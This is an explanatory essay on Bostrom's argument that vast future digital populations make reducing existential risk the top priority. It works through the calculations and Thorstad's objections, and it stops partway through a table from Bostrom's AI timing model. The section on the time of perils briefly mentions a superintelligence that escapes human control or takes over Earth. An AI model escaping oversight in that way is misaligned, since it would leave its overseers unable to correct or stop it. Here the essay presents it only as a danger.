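# Bostrom's argument from vast future digital populations, and its critics

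## What did Bostrom argue, and where does the figure of 10^58 lives come from?

The argument from vast future populations holds that humanity's survival is more important than almost any other cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, set it out in 2003. It starts from the claim that the reachable universe holds enough matter and energy to support an enormous number of future people, most of them running on computers. If humanity dies out early, none of them will live. In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than humans, Bostrom put the number of possible lives at 10^58 (a one followed by 58 zeros) or more. By comparison, about 100 billion (10^11) people have ever lived, according to Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021).

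Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, have used similar estimates to decide what to work on. Some philosophers dispute that such large numbers justify these priorities. The writers Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru also criticize longtermists, and regard the vision behind the argument as a dangerous ideology.

Three terms recur throughout the debate. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a disaster that humanity survives but can never recover from. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving a million people therefore has the same expected value as saving 10,000 for certain. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves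 it.

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its mental life, if that is possible. According to a passage from Bostrom's book reprinted in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), it requires an understanding of how the brain's basic elements function, but no theory of how thinking works. Emulations are one kind of digital people, which are minds that run on computers, whether copied from human brains or newly made. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* gives the example of a simulation of you that responds to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as you would.

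### The 2003 calculation

Bostrom begins *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by noting that stars give off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support good lives, so potential lives are lost every year that no such civilisation exists. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already estimated the loss in our own supercluster of galaxies at 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom thought this unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumed that a civilisation could use all of the wasted energy, and no known technology comes close to that.

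The replacement is a short piece of multiplication. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations (elementary steps of computation) per second, a figure that Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and that presupposes advanced molecular nanotechnology. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^17 operations per second or less, and simulating its surroundings adds little. So:

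- 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star = 10^55 operations per second
- 10^55 ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^38 minds running at once

If a life lasts a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives. The paper rounds this to 10^29.

Bostrom also gives a version without digital minds, for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. It assumes that each star could support 10^10 biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives. The two versions differ by a factor of 10^15, but Bostrom says that what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge." The argument also depends on these lives being worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption,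 because most people think that typical lives are worth living even now, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably make lives at least as good.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom considers and rejects the conclusion that speeding up technological progress even slightly would do more good than any charity could. This would seem to follow if one second's delay means 10^29 fewer lives, but it leaves out the possibility that humanity never reaches the stars at all.

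Suppose a settled civilisation would last T years and produce a fixed value V each year. Delaying it by D years loses D × V, while lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by p gains p × T × V in expectation. The two are equal when D = p × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if T is one billion and p is one percentage point, the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because the true lifespan is longer.

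Because V drops out of the equation, the ranking of safety above speed doesn't depend on the number of lives or on whether any of them are digital. It requires only that the future be very long compared with any delay people could cause. The delays that anyone could realistically affect run to years or decades, and by the same arithmetic a ten-year delay is worth accepting for a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million. The huge population matters for a separate claim, that the future outweighs the present.

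Bostrom concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!" The argument also applies to people who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that a good part of what they value keeps adding up as the number of people grows and that they do not heavily discount future goods. It applies less strongly to people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway, and for them Bostrom gives much more weight to the speed of technological development.

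### From one supercluster to 10^58 lives

The 2003 figure covers one supercluster and one century. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the calculation to the whole cosmic endowment, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. This excludes the most distant galaxies, which are already beyond the range of any ship because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

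How much of the universe ships can reach depends on how fast they go. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), working at Bostrom's institute, calculated this in *Eternity in six hours*. They imagine self-replicating probes, each carrying a payload of perhaps 30 grams that lands on an asteroid, builds what it needs from the rock and sends out more probes. The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a set of mirrors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Mercury is dismantled to supply the material. Each batch of mirrors powers the next round of mining, so the work speeds up, and they estimate that it takes 31 years. The swarm could then launch probes at every reachable galaxy using at most six hours of its output.

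They estimate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. At 99%, the probes would need antimatter rockets to brake at the far end, or would have to coast until the expansion of space slowed them down.

The argument is about what physics permits. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate anything that they can do. Those are large assumptions, but the result holds even with much more pessimistic details. With a 500-tonne payload instead of 30 grams, the launches would take at most 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short on a cosmic timescale. Building the swarm may be harder. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), asks futurists to think harder about what that would take.

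If galaxies average about 50 billion stars, a fifth of the Milky Way's count, the slow probes reach roughly 6 × 10^18 stars and the fast probes roughly 2 × 10^20. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give a range of 10^18 to 10^20 in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a separate estimate of 4 × 10^20.

This time Bostrom first estimated the number of biological lives. He assumed that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that is 10^9 people × 10^7 centuries, or 10^16 lives per planet. Multiplying by 10^19 planets gives 10^35 lives. Replacing planets with rotating space habitats would add many orders of magnitude.

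The digital estimate also depends on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. This limit is proportional to temperature and is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Bostrom assumes computers that work close to this limit and run on all the light of their star.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power from one star | about 4 × 10^26 watts | the Sun's output |
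| Operations per second, one star | about 10^47 | power ÷ Landauer limit |
| Reachable stars | about 10^20 | probes at 99% of light speed |
| Operations per second, all stars | about 10^67 | 10^47 × 10^20 |
| Time for which a star shines | about 10^18 seconds | roughly 30 billion years |
| Total operations | about 10^85 | 10^67 × 10^18 |
| Operations for one emulated life | about 10^27 | 10^18 per second for 100 years |
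| Lives | about 10^58 | 10^85 ÷ 10^27 |

*Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* reprints the extract containing the last three results and the figure of 10^18 operations per second for an emulation. The figures are rounded so heavily that the difference between 10^57 and 10^58 is not meaningful.

The estimate has grown by twenty orders of magnitude since 2003 because the region it covers has about 10^7 times as many stars, each star supports 10^5 times as much computing, and the total now spans hundreds of millions of centuries. Bostrom also assumed that each mind needs ten times as much computing, which reduces the total by a factor of ten.

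### How firm is the figure?

Bostrom calls 10^58 a lower bound, and several things could push it higher. The Landauer limit applies to computing that erases information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasure, could in principle do far more computation per joule. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic point out that the universe is cooling and that a colder computer uses less energy to erase each bit, so a civilisation that saved its energy for the very far future could multiply its total computation by as much as 10^30. More energy may also be available, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Newberry mentions feeding matter into black holes as a possibly better way to extract energy from it. Finally, running a brain may take less computation than Bostrom supposed. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) gives a reasonable range of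 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, which would add between two and four zeros to the number of lives.

Even so, calling the figure a "lower bound" is generous, because the calculation assumes far greater energy efficiency than anything that exists, though less than reversible computing might allow. An emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second, at 3 × 10^-21 joules each, would use 0.003 watts, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. Newberry more cautiously assumes that digital minds would be only as energy-efficient as brains and would get 1% of the starlight, but still reaches about 10^54 lives for the reachable universe, partly by assuming that civilisation lasts much longer.

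An emulation could also need more computation. Bostrom's book gives about 1,000 operations per second for the simplest models of a neuron, 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one, and 1,000 to 10,000 times that for a model that represents the neuron's separate parts. A brain of 100 billion neurons would therefore need between 10^14 and about 10^21 operations per second. If a faithful copy needs the most detailed kind of model, the total number of lives falls to around 10^55. Using Bradbury's older figure of 10^42 operations per star would divide that by another 100,000.

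Bostrom's argument would work almost as well with 10^50 lives as with 10^58, but it could fail for other reasons. Emulation might turn out to be impossible, or emulations might have no experiences. Either would leave only the biological figure of 10^35 lives. The digital lives might also be bad. Bostrom pictures the happiness of each life as a single teardrop of joy, and adds that a great deal depends on making sure the tears really are tears of joy. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) points out that scenarios of this sort all assume today's standard cosmology, and that a revision to it could change them dramatically.

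The figure of 10^58 depends on the assumption that the observable universe contains no other civilisations. Bostrom noted in 2003 that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it before we arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes this problem more pressing, because whatever makes the universe easy for us to settle also makes it easy for others. They ran their equations backwards and found that about 2.6 million galaxies are close enough for probes travelling at half the speed of light to have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99% of light speed and with a five-billion-year start, the number is 388 million.

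No alien civilisation seems to have reached us, which is some evidence that those galaxies are empty, but much weaker evidence about more distant ones. According to *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), we should expect to see no alien-modified galaxies even if expanding civilisations exist. If they spread at close to the speed of light, the light that would reveal them arrives only a little before they do.

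Other civilisations of this kind would reduce humanity's share of space. Dividing it equally among a thousand civilisations would lower the figure only from 10^58 to 10^55, which is still vast. But if the others would fill the space with good lives anyway, human extinction would be a smaller loss, because much of the value would exist without us. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) moves a long way from the idea of an empty universe, suggesting that powerful agents may well exist elsewhere and that their norms should matter to how we build AI.

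### The argument in steps

Bostrom did not present the case as a numbered list, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. A civilisation starting from Earth could settle much of the reachable universe and support an astronomical number of lives there, perhaps 10^58.
2. Those lives would count morally and would, on the whole, be worth living.
3. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, there is a real chance that it will create a future on something like this scale.
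4. People alive today can lower the probability of existential catastrophe, at least slightly.
5. That future would last so long that any delay we could realistically cause or prevent makes almost no difference to its total value.
6. An outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, whenever the wellbeing occurs and whoever enjoys it.
7. We ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.
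8. So we ought to put reducing existential risk ahead of faster progress, and ahead of almost every other good.

The physics above bears on what could exist, and mostly on step 1. It does not show how likely the large future is, and Newberry notes that Bostrom's figures are for how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^58 lives gives an expected 10^49. Newberry's own estimate of the expected number is about 10^30, which is consistent with 10^54 digital lives in the largest scenario only if that scenario has a probability below one in 10^24. Whether to assign so low a probability is a matter of judgement that measurements of stars or computers will not settle.

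These figures don't settle what we ought to do. Someone could accept every number in the table and still deny that unborn people give us reasons to create them, or that tiny probabilities of huge payoffs should guide our decisions. Bostrom defended the priority of existential risk at greater length in a 2013 paper, while Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the usual calculations overstate the value of reducing it. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom doesn't estimate how large the risk is or how far anyone could reduce it. He says only that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation would be enough.

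## Does a huge possible future make reducing extinction risk the top priority?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put numbers on the claim that even a slight reduction in risk is enough. He left out space settlement and digital minds, and counted only the 10^16 lives that Earth could hold over the next billion years, the same figure that he later used for each habitable planet in *Superintelligence*. In a passage that the philosopher Thorstad quotes, he then considered reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8:

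10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

Bostrom's assumptions imply that reducing extinction risk by an amount too small for anyone to detect would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million people. He calls these assumptions conservative, and they don't include any digital people.

### From population estimates to spending

Newberry gives a smaller figure of about 10^14 lives for a future spent on Earth without digital people, assuming eleven billion people per century for a million years. That is roughly how long humanity could expect to last if it faced only natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Newberry thinks the possibility that humans destroy themselves much sooner matters less than it seems to, because it could take at most a million years off the estimate, while surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable would extend it to a billion.

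Including digital people would raise Newberry's total for a humanity that stays on Earth to 10^18 lives. If humanity filled the Solar System, the total would be 10^27 biological lives or 10^30 digital ones. If it filled the Milky Way, the total would be 10^36 biological lives or 10^45 digital ones. Expected values of this kind depend mostly on the largest scenario you take seriously.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use these scenarios to argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. The latest version appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill say that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. Biological people alone could account for that, since even a 0.01% chance that they fill the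 Milky Way contributes 10^32. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they add two lower figures that exclude digital people. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System gives 10^18, and a future confined to Earth gives 10^14.

Their benchmark for helping people now is giving out malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. They compare it with three ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe over the coming century. The table shows lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

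| Spending | If we expect 10^24 lives | 10^18 lives | 10^14 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI work does better than bednets, and the AI row has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence in the AI case. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, which is below the 1% to 10% that experts tend to give. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that chance by a hundredth.

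### Thorstad's objection

Each longtermist entry in the table multiplies a reduction in this century's extinction risk by the number of lives expected afterwards. Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value reasoning for the sake of argument, but denies that the expected number of lives must be so large, because humanity has to survive every later century too.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets out the simplest version, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose that each century of human existence has the same value v, that each carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

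v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected later ones, so the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v, and eliminating it is worth v. These values don't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk gives us more to remove but shortens the expected future we would save.

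If every century has ten billion lives and a 20% risk of extinction, getting through this century is worth 5 × 10^10 lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI, spending $1 billion would then save about 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. That is twice as good as bednets, rather than tens of trillions of times better.

Pandemic spending does worse. Greaves and MacAskill took their figures from a 2017 study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme to strengthen health care. In one of the study's models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. Thorstad reads this model as assuming that the programme reduces biological risk in every future century and that nothing else will end humanity. When he limits the reduction to this century and sets total risk at 20%, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health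 charities.

A constant v may undervalue a civilisation that is spreading through space, so Thorstad also lets value grow. If it grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers expand in every direction, a 10% cut is worth 60.5v at a risk of 20% per century and 75 billion v at 0.02%. Growth therefore makes the cut enormously valuable only if the future is fairly safe. Making the cut permanent has a smaller effect. With constant v, a 10% reduction in every century is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk starts at 20%. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model so that risk and value can change from year to year and a measure can last for any length of time, which might be five years for a law and thousands for an asteroid shield.

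### Period risk and cumulative risk

Bostrom's multiplication has the same problem. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, such as a century, while cumulative risk is the chance of catastrophe at any point in the future. If the risk per century is r, the chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, r must be no more than about 1.8 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Thorstad concludes that a seemingly tiny reduction in cumulative risk can require an immense reduction in period risk, mostly in centuries we don't control.

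The value of reducing extinction risk this century depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Bostrom's calculation assumes they will be safe. If they are, taking 10^-8 off this century's risk would raise humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by almost 10^-8, and his arithmetic would be nearly right. If each later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the same reduction would have almost no effect on that chance.

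Thorstad reworks several estimates of future biological lives on the assumption that risk stays constant:

| Scenario | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10^16 | 4 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^28 |

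The values in the last two rows stay enormous because Thorstad generously assumes that space is full from the first century. Settlement would take time, and at a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about one in five billion.

Thorstad also objects that these figures count how many people could fit, and that people may not choose to have so many children. Global fertility has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. The economists Geruso and Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. In that case, the harm from a war or famine that shrinks the population might be within one or two orders of magnitude of the harm from extinction. Thorstad credits this point to Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025).

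The case for reducing extinction risk also depends on how fast humanity would settle space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on a slightly better chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity then spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the second option is better as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

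Thorstad grants that projecting fertility over thousands of years is very speculative. He also leaves digital lives out of these estimates, because it is unclear whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because digital populations might grow quite differently from human ones. This is a large omission, since almost all of Bostrom's 10^58 lives are digital. People can copy software without raising children, and self-replicating probes don't have to wait for a planet to become crowded. Thorstad says that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. The demographic point is therefore weak against Bostrom's larger figures, but the point about risk still applies, because a digital civilisation could also destroy itself.

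### Could the danger pass?

Longtermists can reply that risk won't stay at 20%. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised, existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and next, and one in a million per century after that. A 10% relative cut now takes this century's risk from 20% to 18%:

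- The chance of surviving this century rises by 0.02.
- The chance of surviving the next one is 0.8, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016.
- At a risk of one in a million, a safe future lasts about a million centuries on average, so it is worth about 1,000,000v.
- The gain is 0.016 × 1,000,000v = 16,000v.

If risk never fell, the same cut would be worth 0.1v. The gain also depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. With the formula in *High risk, low reward*, the gain falls to about 290v if the danger lasts twenty centuries, and to less than half of v if it lasts fifty, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

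Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon. If new technology makes this century dangerous, later technology might make later centuries worse. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk by a factor of many thousands. For example, greater international unity would lead governments to care about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their governments would value survival at most twenty times as much as they do now.

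He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption causes the risk, while most people who think risk is high worry about technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. And safety research can itself be dangerous, because a technology that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

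Thorstad agrees that settling many star systems could eventually protect humanity, because no disaster can spread faster than light. But he expects this to take many millennia, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, which he considers too complicated for a single paper. This is probably the best argument for the hypothesis. A superintelligent system, or a government that controlled one, might be able to detect and stop engineered pandemics and other weapons anywhere. Greaves and MacAskill point out that such a system could copy itself, would not age, and could keep the same goals for as long as civilisation lasts. If it also sped up the development of interstellar travel, space settlement might come much sooner than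 Thorstad expects, and a system with copies around many stars could survive the loss of any one copy.

Greaves and MacAskill, however, describe this kind of permanence mainly as a danger. The system in charge might have escaped human control, or might serve a dictator who wants to rule forever. Humanity or its successors could then survive for billions of years in a bad world. This gives longtermists a reason to care about which kind of future becomes permanent, as well as whether there is a future at all. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and rejects Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It grants strong longtermism but holds that many other measures rival existential risk reduction in expected value. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard arguments establish only a minimal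 form of longtermism and leave open whether a more far-reaching form is true.

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely to be true. If the version in the example has a one in a thousand chance of being true, it still adds 16v to the expected value of a 10% cut in risk, which is 160 times what the cut would be worth if risk never fell.

### How much should tiny probabilities count?

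Defenders of Bostrom's argument can extend this reply. Thorstad's corrections might remove a few orders of magnitude, but the estimates that include digital people would still be huge. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a figure of 10^52 lives. If that figure has one chance in 10,000 of being right, the expected number of lives is 10^48. Dividing by a million to allow for Thorstad's corrections leaves 10^42, and reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion billion would still be worth 10^24 lives.

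If risk stays at 20%, Thorstad's model lowers the expected value by far more than a factor of a million. But we can't be certain that risk will stay that high. The expected value stays modest only if the probability of a huge future shrinks about as fast as its size grows. Even a slight chance that it doesn't makes the expected value enormous again.

This is a good answer to the claim that the expected value is small, but it makes the argument depend on unlikely possibilities. Nearly all of the value comes from the chance that digital people are possible, that risk falls almost to zero, and that our own efforts make the difference. There is also no obvious reason to stop at 10^52. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a much larger population would matter more, and any chance of an infinite one would matter more still. Expected value then can't rank our options, because every action, including doing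 nothing, has some chance of leading to infinite value. Thorstad notes that decision theory for infinite values is unsettled and advises against drawing moral conclusions from it.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain, ordinary good. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die without anyone being saved. Most people think you may save the thousand. In 2009, Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who offers a reward so large that handing over your wallet has the higher expected value, even though he is almost certainly lying. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith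 avoid such conclusions by allowing us to ignore small enough probabilities.

The best argument on the other side comes from Beckstead and Thomas, whose 2020 paper Greaves and MacAskill summarise. Someone with a certain benefit swaps it for a gamble that is slightly less likely to succeed but offers a far larger benefit, then swaps that gamble for another on the same terms, and so on. If each swap reduces the probability by 1% of its current value, about 2,750 swaps reduce it from certainty to one in a trillion. Each swap looks like an improvement. If each one is, and "better than" is transitive, then the last gamble is better than the certain benefit.

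One way to avoid fanaticism is to refuse one of the swaps, however large the new payoff and however small the drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that it leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes the right choice depend on things the choice can't affect, such as how many people live in galaxies we will never reach. The other way is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, which is also hard to accept.

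Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They don't consider the question settled, but they suspect that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great. They also doubt that their case depends on it, because they estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Wearing a bicycle helmet isn't considered fanatical, even though the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is only about one in a million.

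That is a fair point about preventing catastrophe, but the chance of bringing about a vast future is smaller. If the time of perils hypothesis and an enormous digital population each have a one in a hundred chance, and the two are independent, the chance falls from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For someone who gives $100, it is ten million times smaller still. A government could make existential risk a priority without fanaticism, ignoring one-in-a-trillion chances, if a safe and populous future is fairly likely. But if that future is extremely unlikely, the case for prioritizing existential risk on behalf of future people depends on accepting something close to the mugger's offer.

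## Is it a loss if these people never exist, and would digital people count?

The estimates so far count the life of someone born in a million years as equal to yours. But if humanity dies out next year, that person never exists, and so never suffers or misses anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people makes extinction any worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

On the total view, the fact that these people would never exist makes extinction vastly worse, because each happy life that never happens leaves the world with less wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, what matters is the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone wrongs and harms nobody. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view, that morality is about "making people happy,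 not making happy people."

### The total view and the person-affecting view

Narveson's slogan fits how most people think about having children. If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, we don't usually think they have made the world worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person is in itself neither good nor bad. If that is right, 10^58 people never existing is no more of a loss than one person never existing.

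The total view also has a famously unpleasant implication. Suppose ten billion people have a wellbeing of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher, even though their lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. His version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, applies to any population of at least ten billion people, however good their lives. Parfit found it "very hard to accept," and most people share his reaction, according to Venkatesh's *Repugnance and Perfection*.

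Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the repugnant conclusion, because the lives he has in mind are very good. One could hold that a life adds value only if it is much better than barely worth living. On that view, two trillion drab lives would add no value, but a galaxy of flourishing people would still be enormously valuable. A drawback is that the view implies that creating someone whose life is slightly worth living makes the world worse. The intuition of neutrality is a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument, because it applies however good the lives are.

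The main objection to person-affecting views starts from Parfit's (1984) point in *The Non-Identity Problem* that each of us might easily never have existed. If your parents had conceived a few months earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a century or two, everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed.

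In *The Further Future*, Parfit describes a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but the riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time. The community chooses the riskier policy, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Under the safer policy, those victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living despite the catastrophe, the risky policy wasn't worse for them or for anyone else. A strict person-affecting view therefore finds nothing wrong with it. In a later lecture, Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. He thinks killing future people is just as bad even when the policy that kills them is worse for no one.

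This is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that the total view is right. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes two responses. A growing number of philosophers accept the strange verdict that you may create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Others have developed "wide" views, on which you needn't create anyone, but if you do, you should create the person who would be better off.

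Thornley thinks both fail. Wide views have a problem when the choice comes in two stages. You first decide whether to create a person with a barely good life, and then whether to create a different person with a wonderful life. If you say yes and then no, neither decision looks wrong on its own, but together they produce the outcome that the wide view forbids when you make the choice all at once.

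Extinction is the other hard case. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might last another billion years. When the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested this on members of the public, most disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. But many changed their minds when asked to suppose that the survivors would go on to have a long and very good future, so popular intuition doesn't give either side much support.

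### If only people alive today count

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what someone with a person-affecting view should do. He accepts that our choices change which future people exist, so such a view gives almost no reason to act for their sake, which leaves the people alive now. Sudden extinction would shorten their lives by perhaps 40 years on average, a loss he puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern."

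We can check this with Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate of a one-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion spent on AI safety prevents a catastrophe. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. But the estimate assumes a catastrophe risk of only 0.1%. If the risk is 1% to 10%, as the experts estimate, the same proportional reduction would save between 0.08 and 0.8 lives per $100, which is more than bednets save.

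Bostrom adds that some people alive today might live to enjoy the resources of space if technology halts ageing soon enough, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. If longer lives and greater mental powers keep adding to wellbeing at an undiminished rate, even a 1% chance is worth an astronomical amount. But people have to stay alive to benefit, so faster technological progress matters as well as safety. Unlike the total utilitarian, who should always choose safety, the person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

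*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out this trade-off for AI. Some opponents compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, because the disease will eventually kill the patient. In the same way, about 170,000 people die every day from ageing, disease and other causes that superintelligence might be able to prevent.

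His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

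(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold under the same formula would be 33%.

"Now or never" is also an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting costs lives, because about 2.5% of the population dies each year in the model. It's worth waiting only until the risk falls to a level that depends on how quickly research is reducing it. His formula gives these results:

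| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
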